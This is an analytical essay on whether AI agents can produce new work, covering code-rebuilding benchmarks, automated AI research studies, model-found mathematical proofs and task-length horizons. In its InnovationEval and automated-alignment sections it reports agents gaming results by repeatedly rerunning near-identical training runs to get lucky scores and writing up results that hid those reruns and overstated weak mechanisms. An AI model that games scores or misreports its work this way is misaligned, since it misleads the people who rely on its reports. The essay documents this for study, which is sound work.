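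The visible tests may explain why MirrorCode's agents made better use of their budgets. An agent that can see 40 failing tests has evidence that its program is unfinished and 40 places to look for mistakes. In ProgramBench, an agent has to come up with its own inputs and compare the two programs' outputs. If it never tries an unusual combination of options, it will miss any mistakes in how its version handles that combination, and it may stop because everything it has tried works. The MoonBit study fits this explanation, since its best agents had detailed specifications and some visible tests, and completed most of the systems.

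The choice of programs probably matters too, but size can't be the main reason. Half of ProgramBench's programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, little more than half the size of gotree, and no model fully rebuilt even the shortest. A more likely reason is that the agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so it could test special cases that an outsider might never think to try. Yang and colleagues looked for tests that used options missing from the documentation and found none. But documentation can list an option without showing which inputs make it behave unexpectedly. Testing human engineers under the same conditions would help show how many of the tasks are realistic.

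Researchers could test some of these explanations by giving ProgramBench's agents two-thirds of the tests and keeping the time limit the same. A large improvement would show that the missing feedback was a major cause of the low scores. If the scores hardly changed, the budget or the programs themselves would be more likely causes.

### Programs the models may remember

All of these programs are open source, so models may have trained on the original code. Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorisation. The models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did.

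Memorising a program was neither necessary nor sufficient for rebuilding it. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but doesn't rule out that it helped. Estimating how much it helped would require comparing memorised and unmemorised programs of similar difficulty, because the programs that models remember best may be the most famous ones, which also tend to be large and complicated. Their extra difficulty could hide a real benefit from memorisation.

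A model might also remember how programmers usually organise such a program, or which algorithms they use, without being able to reproduce any of the code. A screen of this kind might not detect that. Ruis and colleagues found that models seem to solve simple mathematics problems in much this way. Epoch AI expects models to do about as well on a program they have never seen, but the screen can't confirm this.

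Rebuilding an existing program leaves out much of the difficulty of building something new, even if the program is missing from the training data. In both benchmarks, agents could run the original to settle any question about how the program should behave, and Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC. An engineer with an idea for a new kind of program has no finished version to run and has to decide what the correct behaviour is.

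## Can models devise a method that nobody has shown them?

A researcher looking for a new method has no finished version to copy, but may still have a way to check whether an idea works. Someone who thinks they have found a better way to train language models can train one and measure the result. This makes AI research a good place to test whether a model can find a method that is missing from its training data.

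A method is new to a model if nothing in the model's training data describes it, and new to the world if nobody knew it before. Grading an agent is easier when the method is new only to the model, because graders can see from the published version how large an improvement was possible.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval on this principle. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October. Agents had to match the improvement from a paper they had never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

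GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to keep eight processors busy for more than two weeks. They had no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method, which meant coming up with ideas, programming them, running experiments, interpreting the results and trying again until they succeeded or gave up. Their result was the share of SDPO's improvement that they achieved:

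share = (agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35%. But its method made training much slower, so an engineer with a fixed amount of computing time would gain less than that. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and counted only gains from the method itself, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol knew.

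Fable 5's method did not improve performance. This result may understate the model's ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited what it can do in frontier AI research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

Both agents also inflated their results. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Training involves random choices, so runs of the same method get slightly different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

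The transcripts show that both agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention any. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms. Anyone who relied on the write-ups would have thought both projects had succeeded.

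### Having the idea and carrying it out

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch AI tested them on the same task, and also tested Fable 5 after giving it the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result.

Astra did best, with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. It did not say that it was building on existing work, but it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, got several bad results and abandoned it.

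Giving the agents the idea did not close the gap, so they must also have trouble carrying ideas out. If, after a few poor experiments, an agent drops a method known to work, it could also think of something as good as SDPO and drop that. The original low scores may therefore partly reflect how badly the agents experiment, as well as how rarely they have good ideas.

The test used a single paper, and another might have been easier to rediscover. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded. Many other people looking for better training methods at the time presumably found nothing as good. It would have been fairer to compare the agents with researchers given the same task and budget.

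### Twenty changes out of seven hundred

In March 2026 Karpathy set an agent to work on nanochat, the repository where he had found agents "net unhelpful" five months earlier. Under his autoresearch system, the agent changes the training code, trains a small model for about five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, one processor can run about 12 experiments an hour. The score is in bits per byte, which is the pre-training loss converted to bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. The system keeps a change if the score falls and undoes it if the score rises.

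Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. It worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer one. The training time needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026).

Testing the changes on a second model was important because luck can distort this loop's results, as it can with the reruns in InnovationEval. If 3% of useless changes had looked good by chance, 700 experiments would have produced 21 false improvements. Those would not have helped the larger model, so the 11% gain is good evidence that at least some of the changes worked.

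The changes were modest. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) gives two examples, a missing scaler in the attention mechanism and a lack of regularisation on the value embeddings. Attention determines how much each earlier token affects the next prediction, and a scaler controls how strongly it concentrates on a few of them. Regularisation stops a set of weights from growing too large. Both techniques are standard, so the agent did not invent them, but it usefully noticed where Karpathy had left them out.

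Much of the human progress on nanochat also came from searching among known ideas, though. In a January statement that Willison reproduced, Karpathy said he could beat GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours of training, and that many of the latest improvements came from an existing repository called modded-nanogpt.

It is also unclear whether agents had overcome their earlier trouble. In October they had to fit their code into Karpathy's unusual design, with no score to check whether they had understood it. In March they only had to lower one number, and a bad change wasted about five minutes. The models had also improved by March, so there are too many differences between the two episodes to tell which ones mattered.

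Stronger agents can take this kind of search a long way. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimizer for training a small language model. Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap to the human record in the first 24 hours and 82% in nearly nine days, so persistence mattered. However, some of the tricks behind the human record were probably public, and Fable 5 may have known them. The same model found no real improvement in InnovationEval.

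Public records show no general acceleration in discovery so far. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, tracks the best known results on seven optimisation problems. Language models contributed to the records for nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, a standard image recognition task, but neither record clearly began to improve faster.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Agents have also outdone experienced researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The study comes partly from Anthropic.

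For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

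share = (trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieves 90%, 60% and 0% on three benchmarks averages 50%, but its geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not score well by improving results on only some of the benchmarks. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

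For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the problems were far from solved. In two sycophancy runs, for example, the agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

The 28 human researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

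The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, whereas each of the agents' results was the best of about 150, so luck raised its score. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct.

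In a further test, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents' advantage therefore probably came mostly from testing and revising.

Most of the agents' methods came from the literature. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents' result on sycophancy fell from 29% to 21% in a single run without the literature survey. Removing internet access made no detectable difference.

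This looks like another case of models preferring the usual answer. But the agents weren't stuck with it. On two of the behaviours they switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. They also came up with more unusual methods when Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that could use a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently novel. These are the novelty scores that the judge gave:

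| Source of the method | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working normally | 39 | 42 |
| Human researchers | 36 | 41 |
| Agents required to be novel | 64 | 66 |

The judge may be bad at recognizing new ideas, but it did not rate the researchers' ideas as more original than the agents' usual ones. The more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual ones. In simulated conversations, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

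Some of these agents also resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those 39 involved this kind of resubmission. None of the methods they report came from cheating.

Agents also outperformed human researchers in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The agents worked on an open problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and again had a score to improve.

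### Research questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that beat the 28 researchers, did badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave it more open-ended research. They gave agents questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the answers as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect that the tables of data a model receives have changed in character. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model calls, rented GPUs and internet access.

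The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the paper on changed data 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

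Both reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The agents went wrong by rejecting these hypotheses after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on changed data dismissed six approaches in its first 14 hours, then used the more than 100 hours it had left to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO in much the same way.

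The agents could get feedback by having other models review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. In 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But a list of criticisms is harder to use than a benchmark score, because it doesn't show which problem is fatal or whether the last change helped. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

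Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program. The new agent used a real dataset, while the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes. But the new agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study. But the faults were basic, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

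In an earlier study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents try to write four research papers from start to finish, and three attempts failed. One recurring problem was a bias towards defaults from the training data, as the frequency claim would predict.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to pass off bad results as good ones. The agents dropped their attractive initial claims when the experiments did not support them. But honest research can still be wrong, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A held-out benchmark would expose some of these errors, but many research questions don't have one.

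### Choosing what to try

An agent that can't test every idea has to judge which ones are promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers said which proposal in each pair they preferred, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs on which they felt strongly, but the estimated agreement between human researchers is still just 77%. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time.

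That is not much better than guessing, which would give 60% or more about one time in 25 on a benchmark of this size. However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposal would have worked, so some of the models' choices counted as mistakes may have been good ones.

In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgement by its results instead. It gave models eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data for pre-training, and let them design experiments to improve a score. A separate agent wrote and ran all the code, so the models' programming ability did not matter. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best expert.

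The main measure is how much computing the expert and the model each need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 GPU-hours and the model takes 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 GPU-hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but it is entirely above 1.

In political science, models also seem better at designing a study than at choosing a question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

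### When known methods are enough

Claude Opus 4.8 beat the 28 researchers and also wrote the two rejected papers, so differences between models can't explain the different outcomes. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Chen and colleagues' agents had a score. After about 30 minutes of training, they could see whether a change had helped and build on whatever worked. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and how much evidence they needed.

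But a score was not enough in InnovationEval, possibly because there was less left to gain from known methods. Nanochat lacked some standard techniques, and the small models that Chen and colleagues used could still improve a lot with published ones. In both cases, an agent could succeed by choosing, combining and adjusting what it already knew. InnovationEval's agents started from a strong existing method, and SDPO's improvement came from something they had not read about. Sol seems to have got its 15% from methods it knew.

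On this reading, the agents succeeded when they had a score and known methods were enough to raise it. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their budgets, the programs that ran the agents and the cost of each experiment.

TasteVal may be an exception. Jaffe and Sherburn designed its problems so that reusing a solution to a similar problem would not score well, and Opus 5.5 still beat the experts. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models that had to find SDPO for themselves. If its solutions contain methods that are new to the world, the latest models may already be able to devise a new method when given only a score. But Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check how original the solutions are.

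## Have models produced new abstractions?

In the 1980s Johan Håstad proved that shallow circuits must be enormous to compute some very simple functions. His proof depended on what is now called the switching lemma. Roughly, randomly fixing most of the inputs of a certain kind of formula will probably leave a much simpler formula. Computer scientists have used the lemma ever since, usually without going back through his calculations.

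Håstad answered a question that other people had posed, devised a technique for answering it, and gave others a concept to build on. Language models have clearly answered many questions posed by other people, and there is good evidence that they have also devised new techniques. There is little sign so far of people adopting a model's concept, but most of the relevant results are only about two months old.

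### What an abstraction saves

One way to measure an abstraction is by how much it shortens the programs that use it. For a set of programs with a shared library of definitions,

total cost = cost of the library + Σᵢ cost of program i, written with the library

where the costs can be in tokens. An abstraction earns its place in the library if it lowers the total.

Suppose ten programs contain the same 40-token fragment, which makes 400 tokens in all. A definition of the fragment takes 45 tokens, because it also needs a name, and each program can then use a 3-token call. The total falls to 45 + 10 × 3 = 75 tokens. With only one use, the cost rises from 40 to 48:

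| Number of uses | Fragment written out each time | Definition plus calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 |
| 2 | 80 | 51 |
| 10 | 400 | 75 |

In a 2025 study of how to reorganise code into shared libraries, Žiga Kovačič and colleagues found that this kind of measure matched people's preferences better than the alternatives.

The measure captures reuse but not originality. A function copied from a textbook saves as many tokens as one nobody has thought of before. The result also depends on which programs are in the set. Lattner's example of an abstraction, the intermediate representation, is extra work in a compiler for one language and one processor, and would count as a waste if only that compiler were measured. With five languages and four processors, it replaces 20 translators with nine, five into the representation and four out of it.

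### Libraries and their reuse

Library-learning systems try to lower this total automatically. Kevin Ellis and colleagues described an influential early one, DreamCoder, in 2020. It solved small programming problems, added fragments that its solutions had in common to a library, and used the library on harder problems. In one example it learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest element, and used that in turn to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list with a very short program. DreamCoder did reuse what it had learned, but programmers had known all of these functions for decades.

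Systems built on language models did worse at first. LEGO-Prover, from 2023, stored lemmas from formal proofs for a model to reuse, and its developers reported that it proved more theorems as a result. In 2024 Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, a similar system that stores Python functions, and found that both hardly ever reused anything. The improvements seemed to come mostly from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers to the same problem. Their 2025 follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, found that LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared after they accounted for its extra computing.

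The models in those studies are now old, and newer agents do reuse their own code, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with its Brainfuck library in the study by Sharma and colleagues. That library was a useful abstraction because it hid a lot of awkward detail. But programs that write other programs are an old idea, and the library only had to work for the agent that wrote it.

### Techniques inside the October proofs

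Mathematics offers better evidence of originality, because mathematicians record their methods in detail and a proof checker can confirm that a strange argument works. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of open problems. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) catalogues the techniques in 38 of these groups. For each group, Claude Fable 5.1 read the argument, usually picked out up to three techniques, and compared them with earlier work. It graded each technique as new, a new combination of known parts, incremental or unclear. In more than half of the groups, it judged at least part of the main technique to be new.

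These grades are provisional. "New" only means that the model found no precedent, and for some groups it did not run a fresh literature search. It also found that several techniques closely resemble ones in earlier papers that the manuscripts did not cite. All 38 groups concern prominent problems, where new techniques may be more common than in the rest of the release.

Many of the techniques apply an old theorem in an unexpected place. These are real discoveries, but they rely on concepts that other people developed. One proof uses a 1983 theorem about functions with no approximate fixed points to settle a famous question about an infinite group. An earlier OpenAI result, from May, was similar. It disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Quanta Magazine describes it as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

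### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The clearest case of a new construction is in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. A unique game has many variables, each given a label from a fixed set. Each constraint links two variables, and the label of one determines the only acceptable label of the other. If some choice of labels satisfies every constraint, finding it is easy, because an algorithm can try each label for any one variable and follow the constraints to work out the rest.

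This fails when even the best choice breaks a few constraints. According to the conjecture, it is then NP-hard to distinguish games where some choice satisfies nearly all the constraints from games where every choice breaks nearly all of them. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge range of other problems with no known fast method.

To prove this, the model had to show how to translate any logical formula of a standard kind into a unique game. If some assignment makes the formula true, it must be possible to satisfy nearly all of the game's constraints. Otherwise, it must be impossible to satisfy more than a small fraction of them.

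Proofs of this type write each possible answer as a long table and use random spot checks of the table as constraints. A check might compare the entry at one position with the entry at a slightly altered position. The random alteration is called noise. A table that correctly encodes an answer should pass nearly every check, so the noise should rarely affect the result. But the checks also have to catch tables that don't encode an answer, which requires the noise to affect the result often.

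The model did both by placing the labels, which are short strings of bits, inside a much larger space of long strings and defining a decoder that assigns a label to every long string. The decoder is nonlinear. Its basic block multiplies three numbers in pairs, and the full decoder nests these blocks inside one another.

The noise is designed to fit this decoder. Adding it to a random long string almost never changes the decoded label, so honest tables pass. But any sufficiently rich collection of linear functions detects the noise at least one time in eight. So, roughly, other tables can pass often only if they are mostly simple in structure, and an existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra can handle those.

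The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages that Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, wrote on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", unlike the two standard codes in the field. Xie also found no earlier version. Moshkovitz still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

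Still, the model built on earlier work. In 2018 Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had suggested overcoming the same obstacle with a more complicated test, but could not fit it into a full proof. The model kept the simpler test and changed the noise. Most of the rest of the argument uses techniques that people developed.

People were also inventing new codes for closely related problems. Three weeks before the release, Minzer and two doctoral students at MIT published a proof of the weaker 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that they, too, constructed a new error-correcting code. They had finished the proof months earlier but rushed out the paper when they heard that OpenAI might have proved the full conjecture. The model's construction was therefore the kind of step that leading specialists take, and it led to a stronger result than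 theirs.

According to the model's reasoning summary, the prompt was about the limits of a standard approximation method, and the model took up the Unique Games Conjecture as a subgoal. The conjecture already existed, but apparently nobody had told the model to prove it.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371. A 13-page manuscript in the October release reduced it to 9/4, or 2.25. Andreas Maier reported that in November OpenAI also proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

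Many of the earlier improvements started from a structure that takes little computation and extracted many separate matrix products from it. The blocks of such a structure often share variables, so the usual methods discard blocks until each shared variable appears in at most one. This wastes much of the structure. The new argument keeps all the blocks that share one input. It uses about five times as many copies and combines them with a Fourier transform, which cancels the unwanted terms.

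More unusually, the proof bounds the exponent without giving an algorithm. It uses a theory by Volker Strassen, in which the exponent depends on a family of abstract measures of the size of a multiplication problem. Each measure gives the size of multiplying two n-by-n matrices as n³ᵗ, for some value of t. The exponent is the largest value of 3t across the measures, so showing that t is never more than 3/4 proves that the exponent is at most 9/4.

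The proof does this by looking at polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes only 2a − 1 multiplications, which limits how large any measure of that problem can be. The argument about shared inputs shows how large the measure must be at least. After rescaling, the two limits give

a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(1/t)

When a is very large, this is possible only if 4/3 ≤ 1/t. Therefore t ≤ 3/4, and the exponent 3t is at most 9/4.

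Aaronson calls this a completely different approach from the one behind the earlier records. The ingredients Xie lists, including the Fourier transform and Strassen's theory, are all old. The survey found no earlier instance of the central combination, but a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, which the manuscript does not cite, had used a similar template for a narrower purpose.

Human mathematicians also commonly build new arguments from existing ideas. Both results are hard to reconcile with Lattner's description of models as producing solutions near the centre of past work. Specialists had worked on matrix multiplication for decades, and the model succeeded by departing from their main approach.

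### Other results of the autumn

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came on 26 October. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the new running time as

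2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so no constant c can work.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another refutation that week, which an internal Claude model had found. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains that the algorithm is recursive, and that each level squares the number of nodes in the problem and reduces the exponent, relative to the problem's size, by a constant factor. Repeated squaring makes the problem enormous after very few levels, so the savings grow slowly as the problem gets larger. If each level divided the exponent by √2, for example, making it ten times smaller would take about 2¹⁰⁰ nodes.

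The refutation therefore settles a major question but doesn't provide a useful program. The same analysis finds that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's version tries every possibility on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

An AI-generated idea has also led to a faster algorithm for a more everyday problem, finding a network's minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links that connects every point in the network with the lowest total weight. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson quoted their statement on his blog that month that the main ideas were "entirely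 generated by AI". They checked and simplified the work themselves. Their statement is unusually credible because they had good reason to claim more of the credit.

Some of the autumn's other results are weaker evidence of invention. AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many independent rational solutions its equation has, from at least 29 to at least 32. But Quanta Magazine reported in November that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

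In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, but the origin of their method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is good evidence that agents can carry out a very difficult argument, but while the dispute is unresolved, it is weak evidence that they thought of the approach.

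### Building on a model's ideas

A technique becomes an abstraction in the full sense when people can use it elsewhere without repeating the work behind it. The October release already contains one example, a lemma that OpenAI's model introduced in a proof about three-layer circuits. Like Håstad's lemma, it describes how fixing some inputs at random changes a formula. It rewrites the resulting formula as a sum and difference of narrower formulas, and bounds their total weight regardless of how many clauses the original had.

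Xie then used this lemma to prove a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers, three or more. This is an example of a concept being reused in mathematics, but it is only one case. The new theorem also concerns the same function as the original, and Xie was the person cataloguing the techniques. It would be stronger evidence if specialists with no stake in the catalogue started using the lemma on their own problems.

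*Lowered crossover points* shows that the 3-SAT recursion also refutes another hypothesis, about how quickly an algorithm can find the largest number of conditions that a single assignment can satisfy. Reusing the recursion gained little, because this result also follows from the original refutations by a known argument.

People have also begun to rework the original arguments. Within days of the 3-SAT announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best running time. Mathematicians substantially improved the distance result within weeks of its appearance in May. AI also found an object whose existence an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. According to Quanta Magazine, one mathematician expects it to lead to a "little bit of a zoo" of generalisations.

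The main obstacle is that people must understand an idea before they can adopt it. On 7 October Aaronson wrote that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs so far. Moshkovitz needed an AI model's help to read the Unique Games paper. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper appeared with the label "Human understanding: some parts". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports similar complaints from other fields. For example, Chaim Goodman-Strauss found novel ideas in a paper on tilings but thought it was unnecessarily hard to read.

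Some proofs are also far too long to read. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. At one line per second, reading it would take about 200 days without a break. The proof may contain ideas that mathematicians will use for decades, but passing the checker doesn't show where those ideas are.

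Human breakthroughs can also be hard to read at first. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls checking an early handwritten version of Håstad's lemma in 1985. He followed every step but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition. He didn't really understand the lemma until years later, after he had helped write a different proof of it. If good human ideas can take years to spread, two months without wide adoption is very little evidence of whether the models' ideas are worth adopting.

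### New theories and new questions

Mathematicians also value work that changes which questions they ask. Xie's survey mentions perfectoid spaces, a kind of geometric object that Peter Scholze introduced around 2011 and many number theorists have since used. The survey found no new theory of comparable scope and no new conjecture in the 38 groups.

Noam Brown of OpenAI has similarly said that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. His statement is stronger evidence because he has an interest in presenting the model favourably.

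But the way OpenAI used its model may explain part of this. It gave the model a list of known problems, so a new theory would have been useful only if it helped solve one of them. People who build theories often work for years without a fixed target. To find out whether models can do the same, researchers would have to ask them for new theories or conjectures and have mathematicians judge the results, because a proof checker cannot determine whether a conjecture is interesting. Lattner's second reason for doubt, that no test exists for a new idea, applies much better here than to the solved problems.

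In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, from 4 November, Fortnow (2026) still doubts that models can supply the deepest ideas. He argues that AI won't come up on its own with the new techniques needed to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He also says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he thought it would be a long time before an AI system could fill in the details of his proofs, but less than five years later models were finding such proofs themselves.

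Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, has announced changes to draw more attention to why results are true, instead of treating the problems as a scoreboard. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested thinking of the October papers as something like "raw data". On that view, the models have produced a lot of material for new concepts, but people still have to identify those concepts.

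### Software

There is no well-known case of programmers widely adopting a programming interface, language feature or internal representation that a model devised. The most publicized projects offer little opportunity for new abstractions. A port such as Bun's keeps the original program's structure, and the Claude C Compiler's intermediate representation closely resembled LLVM's. When agents chose their own structure in ProgramBench, they tended to write a few long functions.

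None of this shows that models can't design a good abstraction, since nobody asked these agents to produce one that others would want. Adoption also depends on more than quality, because programmers have to hear about a new interface, trust that someone will maintain it and make the effort to switch. Most interfaces that people design aren't adopted either. Agents that write code for one user at a time may produce useful abstractions that nobody else sees.

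## Is novelty the cause of the failures, and how could that be tested?

New work is often long, with unwritten requirements and no tests yet. Any of these could explain a model's failure, and the model might do just as badly at familiar work with the same problems. For example, Karpathy's nanochat had an unusual design, but that design was also in his head, and the models had no score that would have revealed their misunderstanding.

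### Long jobs

Small chances of error add up over a long job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step job succeeds only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, even if every step is familiar.

This assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. Suppose a test suite catches nine errors in ten and the agent fixes them. The chance of a lasting error then falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the 100-step job succeeds 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. Adding steps lowers the success rate much more when there is no verifier, so an experiment has to vary both the number of steps and whether the agent has a verifier.

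METR measures how success falls with length, using a method described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt the same tasks as the models, and an average of their successful times usually serves as a task's length, t. METR then fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success, p, from t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b(log h − log t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is one half. The constant b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in METR's figures for November, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March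 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

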